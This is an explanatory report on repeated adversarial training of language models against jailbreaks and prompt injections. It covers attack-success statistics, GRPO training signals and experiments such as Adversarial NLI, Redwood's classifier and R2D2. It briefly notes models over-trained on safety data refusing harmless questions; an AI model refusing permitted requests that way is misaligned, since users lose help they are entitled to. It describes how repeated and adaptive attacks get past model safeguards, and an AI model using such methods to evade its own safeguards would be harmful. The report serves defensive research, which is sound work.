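# Repeated adversarial training and targeted feedback in making language models robust

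## Adversarial training and what counts as a handled attack

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers train the model on inputs designed to make it fail, and demonstrate or reward the response they want instead. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s on image classifiers, and developers now use it in the safety training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

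Much of this work on language models concerns two classes of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to withhold, such as help with a cyberattack. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction that someone has planted, often in a web page or email it reads during a task, and that conflicts with what the developer or user wants. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. A lower rate is better for the defender, the model under training.

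Developers repeat adversarial training because attackers keep changing their prompts. Once a model resists an attack, a developer can train on that attack again or look for a weakness the model still has. The choice depends on what more training on the old attack would achieve.

### The training loop

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version of the loop in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They worked mostly with classifiers, such as a model that labels emails as spam or legitimate. Failures are easy to recognise in a classifier like this because the model labels the email correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Each round has four steps.

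1. An attack algorithm takes a random subset of the ordinary training examples and searches for alterations that make the current model fail. The researchers add 200 of these attacked examples to a pool.
2. They draw 1,000 training examples, partly from the pool and partly from the unaltered data.
3. They train the model on those examples with the correct labels.
4. They save a copy of the model for later testing and start again with the updated model.

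The unaltered examples are there to keep the model from getting worse at its job as it learns to resist attacks. In these experiments, accuracy on unattacked data usually held steady or improved. Even this plain form of adversarial training mixes new weaknesses with old ones. After ten rounds, the pool holds 2,000 attacked examples, but only the latest 200 come from attacks on the most recent version of the model. The other 1,800 come from attacks on earlier versions, and the model may already resist many of them.

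A chatbot's answer has no single correct label, so developers need another way to specify the response they want. In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes a good response to the attack, and training makes that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the defender generates its own responses, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Each sampled response or sequence of actions is called a rollout. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) note in *GPT-Red* that supervised training needs complete demonstrations, while reinforcement learning needs only the malicious prompts and a way to score what the model does with them.

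The scoring rule determines what the model learns to do. For prompt injections, Wallace and colleagues define the desired behaviour as ignoring the planted instruction and completing the original task, so a defender isn't rewarded for abandoning the task whenever it sees something suspicious. For jailbreaks, they use a rubric that measures how close a response comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the defender scores better the further its response is from that answer.

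Developers also have to decide where the attacks come from. A fixed attack set stays the same while the model trains. A frozen attacker is a model that writes new attacks but does not learn. An adapting attacker learns from the defender's behaviour during training. OpenAI used one, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6, which is a sign of where current practice is heading. Wallace and colleagues favour moving away from limited collections of attacks because models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to attackers who try something else.

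### When an attack counts as handled

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can refuse the same prompt many times in a row and then give a harmful answer. For this reason, an attack counts as handled in this report only if the current model resists it at a stated rate over a stated number of attempts.

Suppose a tester runs an attack 300 times and sees no failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against a similar inference in medicine, that a treatment does not cause a side effect because the effect did not appear in a small trial. The standard shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/n after zero events in n independent trials, or 1% for 300 attempts. The exact calculation, which appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, sets the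 chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05, where p is the true failure rate. Solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 0.99% for 300 attempts.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the model's failure rate per attempt. At a failure rate of 1%, an attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The table applies the formula to three failure rates.

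| True failure rate per attempt | Chance of passing a 300-attempt test with no failures | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |

A model that fails once in a thousand attempts will pass the 300-attempt test in the middle row about three times in four, yet an attacker with 1,000 attempts will more likely than not succeed at least once. The tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%.

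These figures assume that attempts are independent and that every attempt has the same chance of success. The second assumption often fails, because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. For example, 100 harmful requests might have an average success rate of 0.1% per attempt. If every request has that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at each will succeed on about 63 of them. If ten requests have a rate of 1% and the other ninety never succeed, the average is the same, but the attacker will succeed on only those ten.

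Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to forecast attack success. They give each request its own success probability and model the spread of those probabilities with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The exponent α depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero, and the smaller it is, the more slowly that share falls. Using data from 100 attempts per request, their best estimator predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number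 of attempts. Against one model, one attack was less successful than another on a single attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

Published results on commercial models show the same unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections broke an older Anthropic model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. For the newer Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested prompt injections in 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. With extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but it broke 13. In a companion test of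 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. The success rate was 0.54% overall but above 7% in that scenario. A low average can hide a specific attack that the model handles badly, so the rate and the number of attempts need to refer to a particular attack or scenario.

The count also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Checking only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while using a language model to assess the content of the answers gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

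In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, 50 undisguised harmful requests 100 times each. The same requests had never succeeded in the main benchmark. Over 100 answers, the phrase-matching judge counted at least one success on every request, and the content judge did so on half of them. Some of those answers were incoherent or off topic, and the researchers had no independent labels to measure how often either judge was wrong. Errors also accumulate over repeated attempts, so a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 200 will report at least one break in about 39% of runs of 100 safe answers. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to doubt any claim of robustness that rests on one answer per request.

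### Four tests of robustness

A model can handle every attack in its training data and still be easy to break. How broadly a robustness result applies depends on which of four tests the researchers ran.

The narrowest test repeats the attacks from training. It can reveal forgetting, meaning that attacks the model used to resist now succeed more often, but a model that has only memorised those prompts will also pass. A second test uses new attacks of the same class, such as fresh examples from the same attack algorithm. A model that resists these has learned something about the class beyond the individual prompts.

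A third test uses whole classes of attack that the developers held out of training. Howe and colleagues found that protection can weaken quickly as attacks differ more from those used in training. They trained classifiers against an attack that adds a short string to the end of the input. When they moved the string to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, robustness did not transfer effectively at any model size. The attack algorithm was the same throughout, so whether this counts as a new class depends partly on how one defines a class. Any claim about held-out attacks should therefore state what the developers held out.

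The most demanding test of a defence is an attacker who studies the finished model and adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers mostly reported rates near zero. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in three recent Anthropic models. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks revised the prompt over repeated attempts.

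The term "adaptive" covers attackers of different strength. To test Claude Opus 5 on coding, Anthropic used an attacker that had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. Such an attacker is harder to withstand than a fixed attack set, but probably easier than one that has practised on Opus 5 itself. Anthropic also notes that its testing favours the attacker in other ways, since a real attacker usually does not know the exact deployment and risks detection with every attempt.

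### Diminishing returns, plateau and decline

Repeated rounds of adversarial training can lead to diminishing returns, a plateau or a decline in robustness, and these call for different decisions. With diminishing returns, each round adds less robustness than the one before, but a developer may still want to run more. At a plateau, further rounds of the same training add none. In a decline, they make the model easier to attack.

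Howe and colleagues found that on several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The later rounds lowered the rate by far fewer percentage points, but percentage points can understate late progress. A fall from 1% to 0.1% is less than one point, yet it means an attacker should expect to need ten times as many attempts.

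Plateaus are easy to misdiagnose. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a tester who makes 300 attempts per round should expect one or two failures. If the next round of training halves the rate, the tester should expect about one, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Once a model resists every attack in a fixed set, its score on that set cannot improve, even if its robustness to other attacks is still changing. Whether progress seems to stall can also depend on which attack is used for testing. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the same training kept improving small models against the attack they trained on while their progress against the relocated string slowed or stopped.

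Robustness can fall from one release to the next, but the cause of a decline is harder to identify. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports attack success rates of 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1, on the two families of attack that the testers ran against all three Anthropic models. Successive releases may differ in many aspects of their training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of extra adversarial rounds. To isolate it, researchers need to test saved copies of a model from a single training run, using the same attacks and the same judge.

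Three questions remain for a developer considering another round. The first is what a model still learns from an attack it already handles, which could be further robustness, protection against forgetting, or nothing useful. The second is whether improvement requires targeted feedback, meaning a training signal chosen for, or describing, a specific weakness in the current model. If training on randomly chosen attacks reaches the same robustness against held-out attacks but uses more compute, then targeting is more efficient but not necessary. The third is whether findings about people apply to models, including research on deliberate practice, the psychologist Anders Ericsson's term for practice designed to improve specific aspects of performance through feedback and repeated correction.

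## How much a model learns from an attack it already resists

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each batch of examples, the training software calculates a gradient, which sets the direction and relative size of the adjustment. As the model gets better at resisting an attack, that attack contributes less to the gradient, even if it stays in the training data. In one widely used form of reinforcement learning, the contribution is often exactly zero once the model has learned to resist the attack.

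Let p be the probability that the model responds correctly to an attack, so a failure rate of 1% means p = 0.99.

### The shrinking gradient in supervised training

Suppose the model has only two possible responses to an attack, a safe one and a harmful one. It computes a score z, called a logit, and gives the safe response probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Supervised training lowers the loss −log p, which is large when p is small. The derivative of this loss with respect to z is −(1 − p), so each step raises z in proportion to 1 − p, the probability of the harmful response. The gradient's size is 0.5 when p = 0.5, 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.01 when p = 0.99.

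The gradient never reaches zero, so repetition still helps, but each tenfold fall in the failure rate takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. If every step raises the logit by a tenth of the gradient, a model that starts with a 0.5 probability of resisting the attack needs about 100 steps to reach 0.9, 1,000 to reach 0.99 and 10,000 to reach 0.999.

A chatbot's response is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and supervised training raises the probability of each token in the demonstrated response. A model that refuses an attack every time may still give the demonstrated refusal a low probability because it words its refusals differently. Training on the demonstration then produces a sizeable gradient, but much of it changes how the model phrases its refusals. A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence that the model is becoming harder to attack.

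Many developers also use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradients. A run made up entirely of attacks the model already resists can therefore still change the weights appreciably. In a mixed batch, the attacks that the model still fails on account for most of the update.

### When every rollout scores the same

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so the learning signal depends on how those responses differ. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares a group of G responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

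If all G rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to this part of the gradient. With a pass/fail reward and independent rollouts that each pass with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, derive the complement, the chance of a mixed group, as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G and point out that it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

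| Probability of the right response (p) | Supervised gradient (1 − p) | Chance of no GRPO signal, 8 rollouts | Chance of no GRPO signal, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8% | close to 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.2% | 94% |

The occasional mixed group matters more than the table suggests. Suppose seven of eight rollouts pass with a reward of 1 and one fails with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the failure gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each success gets about +0.38. In general, a lone failure in a group of G rollouts gets an advantage of −√(G − 1), which is nearly −8 in a group of 64.

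In the two-response example, GRPO's gradient on the logit is √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of safe rollouts in a group of G. An evenly split group of eight gives 0.5, and a group with one failure gives 0.33, about two thirds as much. When the probability of a safe response, p, is 0.99, only about one group in 13 contains both safe and unsafe rollouts, and the average gradient over all groups is about 0.026, compared with 0.46 at p = 0.5. A model that resists an attack 99% of the time can therefore still learn from it, but only through rare, large updates, and the developer has to run many rollouts between them.

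Those rare updates also depend on the judge being right. Suppose the defender's true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 200. About five in six flagged answers would then be safe, and a safe answer that was the only one flagged in its group of eight would get the full −2.65. As a defender improves, a growing share of what it learns from an attack it already resists can come from the judge's mistakes.

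### Attacks that always succeed

With GRPO, the defender also learns nothing from an attack that works every time. If all eight responses in a group are harmful and get the same reward, their advantages are zero, just as they are when all eight are safe and get the same reward. Making the attacks harder can therefore reduce what the defender learns. When Chen and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to open-weight Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with harmful prompts, half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe.

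A model can still change when all the advantages are zero, because developers often add two other terms to the GRPO objective. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself, and an entropy bonus rewards varied output. Chen and colleagues show that, if every reachable response is unsafe, these two remaining terms spread probability more evenly over the unsafe responses. In their training runs, responses to difficult prompts became more varied but stayed unsafe.

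The same terms also apply when all eight responses in a group are safe. The KL penalty then pulls the defender back towards the reference model, which may resist the attack less well. Developers can prevent this by excluding uniform groups from these terms too, but training may still be unstable. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that doing so on a set of hard problems reduced instability but did not eliminate it, and that training was most stable when both terms were removed entirely.

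By contrast, the gradient in supervised training, 1 − p, is largest when the model almost never gives the right response, because the demonstration supplies an answer that the model would not have found by sampling. Chen and colleagues applied this by adding safe reference responses to GRPO. In one comparison, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 24% to 50%. Their other changes reached about the same share without the reference responses, so demonstrations are not the only way to restore the signal.

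### Dropping uniform groups

The most direct remedy is to exclude groups with no signal from updates. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely copied version, dynamic sampling, in *DAPO*. They generated 16 responses to each maths problem, discarded every problem where the responses were all right or all wrong, and kept drawing new problems until the batch was full. Without this step, the number of problems the model always solved kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer problems in each batch contributed to the updates.

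Yu and colleagues raised their model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50% by adding dynamic sampling to their other changes. Training required more samples but fewer steps, and total training time changed little. They added the technique last, so its separate effect is uncertain, and they tested it only on maths.

Later measurements suggest that there is a lot of waste to remove. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counted mixed groups over the first 200 training steps of three Qwen3 models, with eight rollouts per group. About 34% of groups were mixed for the smallest model and 44% to 49% for the larger two. Most of the smallest model's uniform groups were all wrong, but the share that were all correct rose with model size.

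The benefits of dynamic sampling are less consistent. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, it limited further improvement after accuracy peaked around step 75 and made each step require more computation. On problems the model usually gets wrong, dynamic sampling strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones, which *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) offers as a possible reason for its inefficiency there.

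A developer who wants a signal from a particular attack can instead keep sampling until both outcomes appear. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 samples on average, which is 3 samples at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.9, 100 at p = 0.99 and 1,000 at p = 0.999. Larger groups have a similar effect and need a similar number of samples. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that increasing the group size cut the rate of uniform groups by 17%, and that about 5% of groups were still uniform after further fixes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes a more selective approach that gives extra rollouts to harder prompts.

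In safety training, it matters whether the developer drops a group or a prompt. If the developer drops only uniform groups, the defender still trains on any group that contains a rare failure. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a 2025 recipe that permanently removes any prompt with a pass rate of at least 90%. That may be sensible for maths problems, but an attack that succeeds one time in ten is far from solved, and a developer who never returns to a prompt cannot see whether the model has forgotten how to resist it.

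### Favouring prompts with mixed results

Dynamic sampling treats a prompt with one failure in 16 attempts the same as one with eight. A finer method ranks prompts by p(1 − p), the variance of a pass/fail result, where p is the probability of passing. This variance peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call it learnability. They show that, under certain assumptions, the expected improvement from one small training step is at most p(1 − p) times another factor.

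Foster and colleagues give only an upper bound, so the model may still learn little from a prompt with high learnability. *MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound that also rises in proportion to the variance, but one of its assumptions already ties the size of the gradient to the variance. The argument is also weaker for standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so removes p(1 − p) from the upper bound. Foster and colleagues note that several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model worked better without that division.

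To test the idea, the researchers drew a pool of maths questions four times the size of a training batch, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained it on the questions with the highest estimated learnability. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, the model matched ordinary training's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and its final test accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher.

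The method reduced training time by less than it reduced the number of steps. When the developer cannot spread the overhead over many training rollouts, the method needs about four times as many samples. In one such setting, each iteration took 280 seconds instead of 220, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps would roughly halve the total time. Suitable questions also became scarcer. On a set of school-level problems, the researchers had to double the pool to find enough of them as the model's training accuracy approached 95%.

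Eight attempts are too few to rank attacks that the model almost always resists. If the model resists an attack with probability p = 0.99, the attack's estimated learnability will be exactly zero 92% of the time, the same as for an attack that never succeeds. Ranking by learnability can direct training towards attacks that the model resists about half the time, but it will miss most of the attacks that still succeed once in a hundred attempts.

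### Learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt

A developer cannot tell from variance alone whether a prompt is useful. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model to guess a coin flip. The results are mixed, so the learnability score is high, but there is nothing to learn. An earlier method from supervised learning, described in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), addresses this problem. It aims to choose examples that are learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt.

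Their method first trains a small model on held-out data. It then scores each candidate example by subtracting the small model's loss from the current model's loss, and selects the examples with the highest scores. An example that the current model has already learned scores low because the current model's loss on it is low. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, so the subtraction cancels much of it. The same happens with unusual examples that are poorly represented in the held-out data.

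On Clothing-1M, a set of about a million clothing images collected from the web, the method needed 18 times fewer steps on average than training on randomly chosen examples. For one type of network, the researchers also counted computing operations, including those used to train the small model, and found a 2.7-fold reduction. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists the extra computation the method requires, which is training the small model, running it once over the whole dataset and scoring the candidates for every batch.

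Mindermann and colleagues also found that favouring the hardest examples can harm training when some labels are wrong. They randomly changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset. Selecting the examples with the highest loss produced a final accuracy of 4%, compared with 50% for random selection and 60% for their method. The high-loss selections contained far more mislabelled images. In adversarial training, the equivalent mistake would be to favour attacks that the judge wrongly marked as successful.

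The method's treatment of unusual examples suits security less well. In ordinary classification, a rare kind of image matters little because few will appear in the test. But an attacker chooses the input and may look for the kinds of prompt that seldom appear in normal use. A developer adapting the method would need held-out data that covers the attacks the model has to withstand, including uncommon ones.

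### Tests in safety training

Most of these savings come from maths or image classification, and there is less evidence from safety training. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with three general-purpose fixes for vanishing advantages on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They measured an average error rate that combines harmful responses on three benchmarks with refusals of harmless requests. Ordinary GRPO had an error rate of 15.5%, and the three fixes had rates between 16.1% and 16.5%. The comparison did not include dynamic sampling or ranking by p(1 − p).

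The researchers' own method had an error of 1.9%. It combines safe reference responses, a different reward for harmless prompts, a KL penalty only on harmless prompts, and a filter that keeps the rollouts whose advantages contrast most. Without the reference responses the error was 4.7%, and without the filter it was 5.4%. Keeping 75% of the rollouts gave the best results at three model sizes, while keeping only 25% generally did worse than keeping them all.

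In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to tasks on which the defender's rewards varied. The attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 22.9% to 17.8%, though it fell further when they weighted only the attacker's updates or only the defender's. These results support concentrating on attacks with mixed outcomes, but they do not show how much computation a developer would save in safety training.

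### What a zero signal leaves open

Each of these calculations concerns a single prompt. A defender that has only memorised its training attacks and one that resists the whole class would both produce groups of entirely safe responses to the training attacks, so GRPO would give both a signal of zero.

An attack that gives no training signal now may still succeed later. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on other attacks can change how it responds to this one. Developers may therefore mix old attacks back into training even when they expect the model to learn nothing new from them.

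In Foster and colleagues' experiments on school-level maths problems, accuracy approached 95% on the training questions but stayed below 60% on new test questions. Prioritising learnable questions raised training accuracy faster but did not change the ratio between training and test accuracy.

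## How robustness changes over repeated rounds of training

When researchers test a model on the kind of attack it trained on, each further round of adversarial training usually improves its score by less than the one before. Other tests give less consistent results. In one project, three rounds made no measurable difference on an ordinary test but doubled the time people needed to find a failure. Most experiments collect new attacks for every round, so their results reflect the larger number of attacks as well as the longer training.

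### People attacking an updated model

Some of the earliest experiments used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether it makes a second sentence true, false or neither. People wrote examples that fooled the model, researchers trained on them, and people then tried to fool the new version. This loop resembles safety training, although the examples were harmless.

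In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three such rounds. After each round, they set aside a test set containing only examples that had fooled that round's models. The table shows the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa as they added each round's examples to its training data. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
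|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on the first test rose by 14.7 percentage points when the model trained on examples from the same round, then by only 2.5 and 2.6 points as examples from the next two rounds were added. Accuracy on each of the other tests rose by about 25 points once the model trained on examples from that test's round. A developer who watched only the first test would have seen progress slow sharply after one round, while the model was still getting about four in five of the later examples wrong. Scores on the later tests were low partly by design, because those tests consist of examples that fooled very similar models.

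The three rounds supplied about 17,000, 45,000 and 100,000 training examples, so some of the later gains may come from the larger amount of data. But when the researchers cut each round to the same number of examples, the later rounds still improved the model more.

The writers' own success rate is harder to interpret. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, then rose slightly to 8.6% in the third. These changes may not reflect repeated training alone, because the researchers also replaced the first round's model, BERT, with the stronger RoBERTa for the second and added news, fiction and other new material in the third. On Wikipedia passages, the only source in the first two rounds, the third-round rate was 6.9%. The writers also turned to wordplay, synonyms and other weaknesses, and examples that relied on numbers fell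 from 38% of a first-round sample to less than 20% of a third-round one.

Three rounds are too few to show where this kind of training levels off. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, using only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly. They compared three ways of collecting examples. One group of writers had no model to fool, a second always attacked the original model, and a third attacked a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 examples per round. The main test was a set of 979 statements about the same passages, which experts wrote without a model to attack, so it measures how well the model understands the passages and doesn't directly test its resistance to attack.

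For the first four rounds, training on ordinary examples gave the highest accuracy. Their benefit soon levelled off, while examples written against the retrained model kept producing gains. After 20 rounds, the model trained on those examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people, so the model could still improve on the test. The researchers stopped there because accuracy on their validation data had begun to level off.

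The gains were also narrow. Twenty rounds of attacks on ten passages improved the models on those passages, but on two other collections of inference questions, the final models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from.

### When the ordinary test has nothing left to measure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied the loop to a task closer to safety. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier with 304 million parameters to reject the next sentence of a story if a character was injured in it. Each of their three rounds introduced a different kind of attack. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand. In the second, a language model paraphrased the examples that had fooled the classifier. In the third, contractors used a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool it.

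The researchers removed one ordinary example for every attack they added, which kept the training set at 166,210 examples throughout. More training data therefore cannot explain why later classifiers were better.

Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. The original classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious sentences, and the three later versions missed three, two and two. There was almost no room for improvement, partly because the researchers had set a strict threshold at which every version also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

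By contrast, contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a sentence that fooled the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Measuring the time needed to find a failure comes close to the most demanding of the four tests, in which an attacker studies the finished model, and the measure has no upper limit.

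Doubling the time needed to find a failure halves the number an attacker finds per hour, which is a modest improvement for three rounds. The later classifiers resisted most of the examples written against earlier ones, but examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. Most of its remaining failures therefore seem to be old weaknesses that the training had not fixed. The contractors may also have underestimated these weaknesses. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers with the same tool, they found more blatant failures, partly because they searched in different ways.

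### How far a few hundred examples go

A more direct way to measure diminishing returns is to vary only the number of safety examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* with three open-weight models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses to 20,000 general instructions, and trained a separate model on each mixture.

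In one experiment, a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total, made the models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. Adding more eventually improved safety by less, and with too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled harmful ones.

The result applies mainly to undisguised requests. The researchers tested the models on new harmful instructions, most of them in sets of about 100, and did not include attacks that searched for a wording the model would comply with. A few hundred examples may teach a model to refuse undisguised requests but leave it vulnerable to disguised ones. A set of 100 prompts is also too small to measure much further improvement once a model does well on it. By the rule of three, 100 safe answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%.

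### Automated attacks that change during training

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so researchers began to automate the attacks. In each round of *MART* (2023), one language model writes new attacks on another, which then trains on safe responses to them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) note in *HarmBench* that these attacks were renewed four times during training.

Violations fell by 84.7% over the full run according to an automated scorer, but by only 53.7% according to human raters. The human figure leaves about three times as large a share of the original violations. If researchers use a similar scorer to choose the training responses, a model may learn to satisfy the scorer faster than it becomes safe. A curve based on that scorer would then overstate progress in every round.

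Mazeika and colleagues updated their attacks far more often. Their method, R2D2, trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 500 steps with a pool of 180 attacks. At each step, it picked eight attacks, revised them to work better against the current model, and trained the model on them. Every 50 steps, it restarted a fifth of the pool from scratch.

On average, the software would have picked each place in the pool about 22 times. The model therefore trained on the same harmful requests repeatedly, but usually in a new form that exploited its current weaknesses. Reusing the attacks also saved a lot of computation. Building one attack of this kind from scratch takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, so building 4,000 would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with 128 GPU-hours for the whole training run.

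After training, attacks of the same class succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models in the comparison. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently, such as using another language model to rewrite the request. The model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, while a comparable version of Mistral scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that wider protection may require training on several classes of attack.

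### Training across model sizes

Howe and colleagues measured in the most detail how robustness changes with training. They applied the loop described at the start of this report to Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with 0.5 to 7 billion. They trained larger models for fewer rounds to keep the total computation similar. The largest Pythia models trained for 5 rounds, a 1-billion-parameter model for 8, and the smallest for 60.

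The attack success rate fell steeply in the first five rounds on several tasks and more slowly afterwards. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each attack and training step required more. Developers would therefore favour a large model if attacks were scarce and a small one if computing power was limited. Models of different sizes improved at similar rates, so large models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

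The researchers also made the attack stronger as training went on. For their main attack, they raised the number of search steps from 8 in the early rounds to 64 by the end, because an attack of fixed strength rarely succeeded against models in the later rounds. Without the increase, those rounds would have produced few new failures to train on.

The researchers also changed how they chose old examples. Once the pool held more than 800 attacked examples, they favoured recent ones and those on which the model had a high loss. They ranked the pool by a combination of recency and loss, and an example 140 places lower was half as likely to be selected on each draw. An example 1,000 places lower was about 150 times less likely to be selected. The continued improvement therefore came from training that concentrated on new and difficult attacks, and it does not show what repeating every old attack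 equally would have achieved.

Robustness carried over to an attack with twice as many search steps as the strongest used in training. It also carried over to a different and weaker method of building the attack string, and this improvement showed no sign of plateauing in the range studied. Training on random strings, a weak attack, was less useful. It lowered the success rate of the main attack from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and large models benefited less. The researchers suspect that small models learned a simple rule for ignoring unexpected text, while large models already needed more sophisticated attacks to learn anything.

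### Attack and defence with more computing power

The success rates in these experiments apply to an attacker with a fixed amount of computation. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly as the attacker spends more, including after adversarial training. They describe the relationship with the equation

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀(κ) + b,

where ρ is the probability of success, κ is the attacker's computation, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When success is rare, ρ is approximately 10^b × κ^a. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker who spent 100 times as much would succeed ten times as often. A low success rate after many rounds can thus rise again if the attacker searches for longer.

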